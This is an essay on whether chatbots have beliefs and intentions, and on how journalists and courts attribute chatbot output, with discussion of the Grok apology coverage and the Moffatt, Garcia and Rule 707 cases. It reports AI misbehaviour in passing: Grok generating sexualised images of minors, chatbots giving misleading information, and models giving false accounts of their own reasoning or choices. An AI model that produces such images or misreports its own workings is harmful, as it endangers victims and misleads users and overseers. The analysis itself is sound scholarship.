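The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory on this kind of usefulness. An opponent can predict a chess computer's next move better by assuming that it wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move than by studying the physics of its circuits or its program. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance, and held that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs. Philosophers call the general view interpretationism. As Lederman and Mahowald define it, a system has beliefs, desires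 and intentions exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well such predictions work for nine language models. In one task, a model read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf. In separate prompts, the researchers asked the model sixteen questions about the same player. Some were about how likely the player was to be the werewolf, and others called for decisions, such as whether to vote the player out or accept a bet at given odds. The other two tasks were screening patients for kidney disease and predicting the results of social science experiments.

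If the model has a belief about the player, a single number *z* between 0 and 1, its degree of belief, should be enough to predict all sixteen answers. For yes-or-no decisions, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

logit P(yes | *z*) = α + β logit(*z*), with β > 0

where logit(*z*) = ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)). The condition on β means that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely, while α and β together determine how strong the belief must be before "yes" becomes the likelier answer.

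They estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, one plain question about the probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models were less consistent. For example, they often needed a stronger belief to say "yes" when the same decision was presented as a bet.

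If a capable model says that a player is probably the werewolf, an observer can often predict how it will vote and bet. That strongly supports saying "it believes", in Dennett's sense, but gives much less support for "it meant", because the experiment did not test whether the model wanted to convey anything to anyone. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

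A sceptic might point to Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table. If the programmers stored consistent replies, the machine would be as predictable as a person. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as a believer is enough to be one, from supplemented interpretationism, which adds background conditions. Only the supplemented view can deny that Block's machine has beliefs, and defenders of that view must say which conditions matter and whether chatbots meet them.

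Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids this dispute by speaking of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes Chalmers calling such states "cheap", since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon objects that even ELIZA could have a quasi-desire to know more about its user, although talking to ELIZA is nothing like talking to a modern chatbot. But a large, coherent set of quasi-beliefs is harder for a system to have. ELIZA, for example, would not give consistent answers to sixteen questions about a game of Werewolf.

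The computer scientist Murray Shanahan thinks that talking about a chatbot's beliefs is natural in Dennett's spirit but needs caution. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) raises the concern that a simple chatbot cannot check what it says, whereas a person asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over and look. Shanahan thinks less caution is needed when a system can take in images, and less still when it controls a robot. By this standard, an agent that can search a disk is a better candidate for believing that a file exists than for believing that the pot is full.

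### The Whole Hog thesis

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the caution. According to their Whole Hog thesis, ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans, that asserts, believes, wants and plans. They leave consciousness out of the discussion. Their argument starts from an everyday observation: if we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells us that the answer is Paris. They then add a series of links between mental abilities:

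- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
- Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows something believes it.
- Anything that answers questions performs speech acts, which are actions.
- Anything that acts has intentions, and anything with intentions has goals.

Much of their case consists of replies to objections. To the objection that ChatGPT is "just autocomplete", they reply that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton but is also money. A true description of how something works or what it is made of does not rule out other descriptions. They also deny that ChatGPT's errors show that it has no mind, since children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody doubts that children have minds.

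These replies are good, but they show only that ChatGPT might have beliefs. The argument that it does have them depends on what "answers" means in the opening observation. A departure board answers the question of which platform to go to, in the sense that passengers can find the answer on it. If ChatGPT answers questions only in this sense, it does not follow that it acts. If "answers" means performing the act of answering, it does follow, but a sceptic will deny that anyone can simply observe ChatGPT performing that act. Cappelen and Dever reject the idea that such descriptions of ChatGPT are loose talk, metaphor or pretence. They may be right that users sincerely believe what they say, but a sincere description can go beyond what the user has observed.

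Stone and Stojnić have a different complaint. They ask, "What could communicative intentions be if ChatGPT has them?" and argue that Cappelen and Dever do not say where Grice's definition of such intentions goes wrong or what should replace it. They credit Cappelen and Dever with suggestions about how a system's states could get their content, for example from training data and error signals, but content alone does not make a state an intention.

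*Going Whole Hog* contains material for a reply. Cappelen and Dever point out that people routinely discover each other's intentions without examining brains or settling on a theory of mind. They say that seeing an action is strong evidence of an intention behind it, even if actions don't by definition involve intentions. On this approach, one can know that ChatGPT has intentions before knowing what they consist of, much as people knew about each other's intentions before they knew about nerve cells.

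The reply explains how we could know that there are intentions, but Stone and Stojnić want to know what those intentions would be. A defender of the Whole Hog thesis could answer by describing what the intention would do. Suppose ChatGPT explains a tax rule and the user's next message shows a misunderstanding. If a state inside the system represents what the user was supposed to learn, and leads the system to try other explanations until the user has learned it, then that state does much of what a communicative intention does in a teacher. We could look for such a state. If the system just produced a plausible next message each time, and nothing stayed fixed between attempts, the Whole Hog thesis would be hard to defend.

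### Coining a name

Lederman and Mahowald argue for attributing beliefs and intentions from a narrower starting point, the name "Marion Starlight", which GPT-4 apparently invented for Robespierre. If GPT-4 has beliefs and intentions, the explanation is simply that it chose Robespierre, intended the name for him and wrote down what it believed about him. If it only passes on what people have written, the explanation has to be more complicated, and Lederman and Mahowald think it also predicts less.

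A better explanation is evidence of beliefs and intentions if interpretationism is true, since on that view having them just is a matter of what best explains the behaviour. But one need not be sure of interpretationism for the case to count. Write *A* for the claim that the model has attitudes and *I* for interpretationism:

P(*A*) = P(*A* | *I*) P(*I*) + P(*A* | not *I*) P(not *I*)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives interpretationism a probability of 0.3, and that the invented name raises P(*A* | *I*) from 0.4 to 0.6 but leaves P(*A* | not *I*) at 0.1. Then P(*A*) rises from 0.19 to 0.25. The name is therefore some evidence for *A*, but only modest evidence for anyone who doubts interpretationism.

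The short explanation also assumes that GPT-4 had chosen Robespierre by the time it produced the name "Marion Starlight". *The Artificial Self* notes that AI systems readily claim to have made hidden choices that they did not make. A model could instead produce one clue after another, each consistent with the earlier ones, until the clues fit only one person. Researchers could test this by keeping the text up to "Marion Starlight" and generating the rest many times. If the later clues sometimes described Robespierre and sometimes Marie Curie, the name probably referred to no one when it first appeared, and the explanation that GPT-4 intended to name Robespierre would be wrong. If the clues nearly always described Robespierre, the short explanation would be much more plausible.

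### Who or what is speaking

Anyone who says that ChatGPT believes or means something also has to specify what "ChatGPT" refers to. It could be the trained network, one running conversation, or a character in that conversation.

The network is a poor candidate for having beliefs and intentions, though it is the obvious one, because it is a set of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. A particular computer is also a poor candidate, because a company may send successive messages in the same conversation to different machines. According to Congdon, Chalmers settles on what he calls a thread, a series of processing steps that each receive the conversation so far and often run on different machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes his comparison of a thread to an Amazon shopping cart, which remains a single cart with the same things in it even though computers around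 the world may store and update it. Chalmers thinks a thread can survive even a change of network, because the new network takes over the whole conversation.

Shanahan's work suggests attributing beliefs and intentions to the character a chatbot plays. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) recommends describing a chatbot as playing a role, so that people can use words like "knows" and "thinks" without attributing human traits to the network. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes the network as a simulator that generates many possible characters "in superposition", meaning that the conversation so far may fit several characters and further text narrows them down.

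Philosophers disagree about whether such characters could have minds. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) attributes to the philosopher Jonathan Birch the view that these characters are illusions and so have no mental states. The paper defends realism about characters, according to which a character emerges from a conversation and depends on both the user and one or more models. *Fictionalism about Personas* treats characters as fictional and objects that realists cannot explain how training would produce their mental states. Anthropic offers a partial explanation, which is that a network has to learn patterns that capture how different kinds of people think and act in order to predict what people write. But novelists also learn such patterns, and this does not give their characters minds.

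A conversation in *Going Nova* shows why the choice of speaker matters. A user called Bob had been talking to a chatbot called Nova. When someone tried to convince Bob that Nova was not sentient, the chatbot generated a claim that it really was a sentient AI. The sceptic then told the chatbot to leave the role-play and become a dim-witted character called Robert, and asked Robert how it had been deceiving Bob. When Bob asked for Nova back, the chatbot, as Nova, generated an admission that it was not self-aware.

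Suppose also that on the same day another user asked the same network whether it was sentient, and the answer was no. Each column of the table treats one candidate as the speaker that claimed to be sentient.

| Did the speaker that claimed to be sentient also ... | The network | The conversation | The character Nova |
|---|---|---|---|
| tell the other user that it was not? | yes | no | no |
| explain, as Robert, how it had deceived Bob? | yes | yes | no |
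| later admit to Bob that it was not self-aware? | yes | yes | yes |

If the network is the speaker, it constantly contradicts itself across unrelated conversations. If the conversation is the speaker, it made a claim and then undermined it. If Nova is the speaker, Robert's explanation is another character's testimony, and Nova changed its account only at the end.

Smolin and Wilder have some evidence about how far conversations differ from the network they share. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and repeatedly asked for a probability after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning came before them. Answers from one line still helped predict decisions in another, but usually less well than answers from the same line. So some beliefs seem to belong to the network and others to a particular conversation.

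Congdon objects that quasi-beliefs often do not last even for one conversation, because a user can reverse them by telling the chatbot to play a villain. Congdon also doubts that the same speaker is still there when the user tells the chatbot to act as a Python interpreter and output only code. These cases are a problem for treating everything in a conversation as the opinion of one believer. They are less of a problem for reporting what the chatbot "said", since people can also recite a villain's lines without becoming someone else.

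The best subject for a sentence about a chatbot may depend on the verb. "Said" suits the conversation, because the words appeared there and another reader could find them there. "Knows that Madrid is the capital of Spain" suits the network, because it gives the same answer in nearly every new conversation. "Wants to be free", in a story about a robot, suits the character. A reporter who cites that story to claim that ChatGPT wants to be free misattributes the robot's wish.

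### "I am in pain"

If ChatGPT outputs "I am in pain", quoting it directly shows only that it produced those words, and reporting that ChatGPT said it was in pain adds only what they mean. Neither implies that ChatGPT feels pain. Even in Dennett's sense of belief, a system could believe that it was in pain and be wrong. According to *AI Wellbeing*, most theories do not require a believer to be conscious, so a system could consistently act as if it were in pain, and count as believing that it was, without feeling anything.

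How strongly the words support the claim depends on how much more likely they are if the system is in pain than if it is not:

P(pain | output) / P(no pain | output) = [P(output | pain) / P(output | no pain)] × [P(pain) / P(no pain)]

When someone steps on a nail and says "I am in pain", the statement is strong evidence that they are, because people seldom say this without a reason. The same statement from a chatbot may be almost no evidence of pain. Human writing is full of complaints about pain, so a network trained to continue such writing will produce them in suitable contexts whether or not it feels anything.

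Other first-person outputs support this doubt. *The Artificial Self* notes that AI systems occasionally claim to have taken physical actions or learned things from personal experience. Dung and Thormann (2026) discuss a language model that describes its stage fright, which readers can easily understand as the model playing a human performer. If such sentences can come from human writing with no matching event in the machine, so can "I am in pain". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* also treats self-reports as weak evidence.

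*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) suggests thinking of a model that discusses its own consciousness as playing a character who does so. This makes the words poor evidence about the model, but it does not show that the model feels nothing, since an actor playing a man with a toothache may have one himself. For the same reason, Nova's final denial was no more reliable than its earlier claim. A company can train a chatbot to output "I have no feelings", and if the training would produce this sentence whether or not the chatbot had feelings, the sentence is as uninformative as a claim to have them.

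*Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness* offers an argument for giving self-reports some weight. It imagines that we find aliens with silicon brains. We would be unsure whether they were conscious, but we should think it more likely if they started talking to us. The essay concedes that the argument is weaker for chatbots, because people built them to talk. This is a large concession, because the aliens' talk would be persuasive only if nobody had trained them on human descriptions of experience. If they came up with a word for pain themselves, we would need to explain why, whereas training already explains a chatbot's use of the word.

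Pelczar argues in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that a machine can have a conscious mind if its inputs and outputs are organised comparably to a human brain's, regardless of what happens in between. This makes behaviour much more important as evidence. But a brain also receives signals from skin and organs and controls muscles, so even on this view, a text-only system's fluent talk about pain would be a small part of what is needed.

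The experiments with injected concepts show that a model's reports can depend on its internal state. Researchers could check those reports because they knew when they had injected "bread", but they cannot check reports of pain in the same way because nobody knows which state of a network, if any, would be pain. They could look for a state that does some of what pain does in people, such as making the system avoid something even when doing so interferes with its other goals. The sentence "I am in pain" would be much better evidence if the system produced it whenever that state was active and only then, regardless of which character it was playing or whether the user had mentioned pain. Searle could still reply that the state has some of the effects of pain but does not hurt.

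## Reports of machine output in news and in court

In the first days of January 2026, several news organisations treated the words "I deeply regret" as an apology from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. The phrase sounds like a report of a feeling, as "I am in pain" does. Users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it had been posting the altered images in public replies. On 28 December it had posted a sexualised image of two girls, whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16.

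### An apology on request

Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* traces the apology to a user who asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". The note expressed deep regret, called the incident "a failure in safeguards" and stated that xAI was reviewing the matter. A request for "a defiant non-apology" produced a post that dismissed the image as "just pixels" and told critics to "Deal with it". Other users had Grok rewrite the apology in the voice of the Star Wars character Jar Jar Binks.

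Molloy's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (2026) collected the headlines that followed. Newsweek's was "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls". Reuters began its headline with "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images", but later changed it and added reporting. CNBC reported that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the issue. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) used the verb "admitted", but also reported that a user had requested the note and that xAI had not posted it.

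The note is very weak evidence that anyone was sorry, because Grok would probably have produced an apology when asked whether or not anyone at xAI regretted anything, just as it produced a defiant response when someone asked for one. There was also little sign that the problem had been fixed. According to Techdirt, Wired found several days later that Grok had published at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or partly undressed in under five minutes.

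Molloy mainly objects that such headlines make xAI appear to have answered for its product. "Grok says" suggests that someone at the company had found the problem and was dealing with it, but the company had sent Reuters only an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Lorenz (2026), in *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, compares the coverage to quoting headlines from Google's search results as Google's official response to a scandal.

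Both writers also argue that Grok cannot apologise because it is not conscious, but their complaint does not need this premise. If a stranger on X had persuaded an xAI intern to write a heartfelt apology, the intern would have been conscious, but the note still would not have been xAI's apology, because the company had not authorised it.

In ordinary English even a sign can say something, so Molloy goes too far in claiming that Grok "didn't say anything". "Grok says" was accurate about the words on the screen, but it was misleading because it left out the request and put Grok where readers expect a spokesperson. Writers also find it hard to avoid describing machines in human terms altogether. Molloy's own article describes a chatbot that would "happily generate" exploitative images.

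Reporters did have a real difficulty, which was that the company would not comment. Lorenz quotes the technology journalist Casey Newton, who had some sympathy for colleagues who asked xAI for a response, got a brush-off, and were left with only Grok's reply. But a refusal to comment is itself news, and Molloy suggests the headline "xAI Responds to CSAM Reports With 'Legacy Media Lies'". (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

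The automatic reply was also machine output, but a reporter can attribute it to xAI because the company presumably chose the words and set up a system to send them to journalists, whereas nobody at xAI seems to have chosen the words of the apology. Molloy's headline could still mislead slightly, because the reply was not a specific denial of the reports about children. Lorenz notes that every email to the press office got the same reply.

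The table compares Newsweek's headline with three possible rewrites.

| Headline | What it commits the writer to |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls | Grok performed an act of apology, which readers may take to include regret and responsibility. |
| Grok Says It Regrets Sexual Image of Young Girls | Grok's output had this content. Readers may also assume that it was Grok's settled position, which the defiant post contradicts. |
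| Grok Outputs "I Deeply Regret" After User Requests Apology | These words appeared, and a user had asked for an apology. |
| xAI Gives No Explanation for Chatbot's Sexual Image of Young Girls | xAI is responsible for the chatbot and has not explained the image. |

For a story about who should be held responsible for the image, the headline about xAI is the best of these. A reporter can defend it without deciding whether Grok means what it outputs. The body of the article can still include the note, with the request that produced it. The article should also mention the user who asked for the image, since blaming the company does not excuse the user.

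### What newsrooms advise

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stylebook many journalists follow, published guidance on writing about AI in August 2023. According to Meir's summary in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, journalists should avoid language that attributes human characteristics to AI systems, not use gendered pronouns for them, and remember that the people who build them have their own biases and aims.

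Garance Burke, the AP journalist who led the work, explained the reasons to Justin Hendrix in an interview in Hendrix and Rand's *Choosing Our Words Carefully* (2023). She said that writing about AI models in human terms often overstates what they can do, and that audiences might be better off knowing that some of these systems are just "guessing the next word". That was a reasonable short description of a chatbot in 2023, but readers would learn little from it about a current agent that runs programs and checks the results.

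The advice clearly counts against "Grok apologizes", and probably against "admits", which suggests reluctance. It is less clear whether "says" attributes a human characteristic, since people also use the verb for signs and letters. Hendrix also describes a stricter policy from Emily Tucker of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, which is to attribute agency to the people who build and use a technology, never to the technology. This works well for the images, because users asked for them and xAI built the system that made them, but less well for a false sentence that nobody asked for or chose. Writing "xAI said" would attribute to the company an opinion it may not hold, so the reporter would have to write something like "xAI's software produced the sentence".

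The latest edition of the AP Stylebook, the 58th, came out in May 2026 with an expanded chapter on AI. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, lists new entries on "AI slop", "vibe coding" and "AI agent", but no new advice on reporting verbs. The entry on agents may still help reporters choose a verb. It describes an agent as a system designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution, and advises writers to explain what the system is for. A reporter who applies this description to Grok's apology will find that Grok apologised on nobody's behalf, or at most on the user's.

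### Moffatt and the airline's chatbot

xAI stayed silent when newspapers treated its chatbot as a spokesperson, but Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a customer. Rivers (2024) decided that case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives, and its answer stated that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page that ruled out claims made after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of $1,630.36 and applied for a partial refund six days after asking the chatbot. The airline refused, although a representative acknowledged that the chatbot had provided "misleading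 words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

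The claim was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had carelessly made an untrue or misleading representation, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of this and awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. An employee may have written the answer in advance, or a language model may have composed it. The difference would matter a great deal to a philosopher asking where the sentence got its meaning, but Rivers could decide the case without knowing. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept his findings, since they could take "untrue" to mean untrue as any customer would interpret the text. Löhr worries that nobody may be responsible for a chatbot's sentence, but here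 the airline was responsible because it had put the chatbot in front of customers and had not taken reasonable care that its answers were accurate.

The decision does not imply that everything a chatbot outputs is a statement by the company that runs it. Moffatt had used the airline's own website to ask about fares, and had good reason to rely on the answer. Someone who read Grok's note and knew that a user had ordered it would have had much less reason to rely on the statement in it that xAI was reviewing its safeguards. The company might still be responsible for harm that Grok caused, but this would not make the note a promise from xAI.

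### Garcia and the meaning of "speech"

Character Technologies used a different defence in the US case *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued after her teenage son died by suicide, alleging that his conversations with one of the company's chatbots had caused his death. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, citing the First Amendment's protection of speech.

The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* describes how both sides argued about intention. The mother, Megan Garcia, argued that the output deserved protection only if there was an intention behind it, and that the chatbots had no intentions in the human sense. The company replied that the conversations were "pure speech", so the court did not have to look for an intention to convey a particular message. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado,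 supported Garcia with a brief comparing the output to works that get no copyright because no human created them.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the case to continue. In her view, the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) should count as speech. She was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". Courthouse News reported that she had said the company's language models "are not speech", although its article later quoted her more cautious words. The indirect report was less accurate than the quotation, because she had declined to hold that the output was speech but had not held that it wasn't.

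Conway also found that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech". She allowed Garcia to pursue claims against Google over its alleged role in developing the technology, according to a report on Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises the reasoning and asks what role the company has under the First Amendment if it claims to be neither the listener nor the publisher.

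Conway's views are consistent with each other. If a government banned people from reading the story in Walton's cracked rock, the ban would restrict the readers, even though the rock has no rights and nobody wrote the story. The law professor Andrea Roth notes that whether machine output counts as "speech" depends on what legal protection is for. If protection is mainly for political expression, it may cover little machine output, but it may cover much more if it is also meant to help people find the truth by giving them access to many ideas. Neither purpose requires a court to find that the machine intended anything.

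The question still mattered in practice because constitutional protection might have blocked the lawsuit. In June 2025 FIRE, a free-speech organisation, supported an immediate appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) emphasised that people use AI to communicate, find information and create knowledge. The case instead moved towards collecting evidence, and MLex reported that the company hoped to change Conway's mind later. The parties then settled without a final ruling on whether chatbot output is speech.

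### When a witness quotes a machine

Suppose a trial turns on whether a shop was open at nine in the evening. A witness who testifies that the shopkeeper said it was open is giving hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof of what it states. US courts generally exclude hearsay, with many exceptions, because the speaker is not there to take an oath and answer questions. If the witness testifies that ChatGPT said the shop was open, the hearsay rule does not apply, because the Federal Rules of Evidence define a "declarant", the maker of a statement, as a person. The rule would not exclude either report if the witness gave it only to explain why they had gone to the shop.

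Roth, in *Machine Testimony* (2017), gives the example of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, whom US officers arrested near the Mexican border in 2003. Prosecutors charged him with illegally re-entering the country, but he claimed he had been on the Mexican side. An officer testified that she had entered the coordinates from a GPS device into Google Earth, which marked the place with a digital tack north of the border. A federal appeals court called the tack a "clear assertion" and accepted that it would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had put it on the map. The court treated the tack like physical evidence because a program had put it there, and so recognised an assertion without identifying anyone who had made it.

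Roth thinks that treating the tack like physical evidence overlooks that jurors have to rely on the machine much as they rely on a witness. They can examine a bloodstained knife and draw their own conclusions, but they cannot tell from a tack whether the GPS reading was wrong. A machine cannot forget as people do or decide to lie, but its design may cause it to give false results, its output may be ambiguous, and it may analyse the facts badly. Software that interprets DNA may correctly link a suspect to a sample and still be badly wrong about how strong the match is.

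Roth does not accept that the programmer is the real speaker either. In a case about a machine that tests blood for drugs, an appeals court pointed out that the technicians had only the machine's data, so they could not have confirmed the result from their own knowledge. Roth compares a programmer to an expert witness's doctoral supervisor. The supervisor influenced how the expert thinks, but a court does not treat the expert's opinion as the supervisor's statement.

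Some machines only pass on what a person said. If ChatGPT had copied the opening hours from a notice on the shop's website, the notice would still be the shopkeeper's statement, and the hearsay rule could apply to it. If ChatGPT had composed an answer from several sources, there might be no particular person to call as a witness. A court may therefore need to know how ChatGPT produced its answer, even if the court never asks whether ChatGPT meant it.

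Roth does not want courts to exclude machine evidence as broadly as they exclude hearsay. The other side should be able to test the machine with different inputs before trial, see its earlier outputs, and examine its source code where necessary. At trial, lawyers could challenge the machine by showing that it had given inconsistent results, and judges could warn jurors about its weaknesses. Roth argues that these safeguards should depend on whether they help juries reach accurate decisions, not on whether machines think. A further worry in criminal cases is that the state could avoid responsibility for an accusation by letting a machine make it. Molloy has a similar worry about companies and their chatbots.

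Unlike a GPS device, a chatbot can answer questions about its own output, but cross-examining it would be a poor test of that output. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it had added 36 and 59, and ChatGPT's explanation of why it had said the shop was open could be just as unreliable. A lawyer would learn more by asking the original question many times in new conversations and comparing the answers with records of when the shop was open.

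### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert witnesses in US courts to show that their methods are reliable, but a party may be able to avoid this rule by presenting a machine's result without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably would not help, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

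In 2025 the committee therefore proposed Rule 707, which would have applied the standards for experts to "machine-generated" evidence whenever the same evidence from a human would count as expert testimony. Law360, a legal news service, reported that the draft made an exception for basic scientific instruments. The public could comment until February 2026, and most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. They disagreed about whether AI evidence should always need an expert to support it.

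The committee revised the draft in May 2026 to cover "artificial intelligence" and require advance notice to the other side. The new version also normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as good validation studies. One would test an instrument the same way, and the approach works even if nobody can say what the system's internal states are about.

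The committee decided not to seek public comment on the revised version yet. A senior committee took no action in June and sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October to discuss whether the rule was needed. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 707 is still a draft and looks unlikely to become law.

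The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. His abstract, quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), notes that no rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Under his proposal, courts would start by treating a report of what an AI said like a report of what another person said, and then use the existing framework to decide which AI statements to admit.

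Roth had rejected this approach in 2017 because the hearsay rule is built around oaths, physical confrontation and cross-examination. Many of its exceptions also fit machines badly. One admits statements people make under the stress of a startling event, on the theory that they have had no time to invent anything. The Haub Advocacy blog points out that AI systems don't get startled. Courts would have to ignore such exceptions or replace them with tests of accuracy, which would bring Bellin's proposal closer to Roth's.

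Bellin's proposal has one advantage over Rule 707, which would probably not cover the testimony about the shop, since saying that a shop was open takes no expertise. Under Bellin's wider definition of hearsay, "ChatGPT said that the shop was open" would face the same initial objection as "The shopkeeper said that the shop was open", whether or not ChatGPT meant anything by it.
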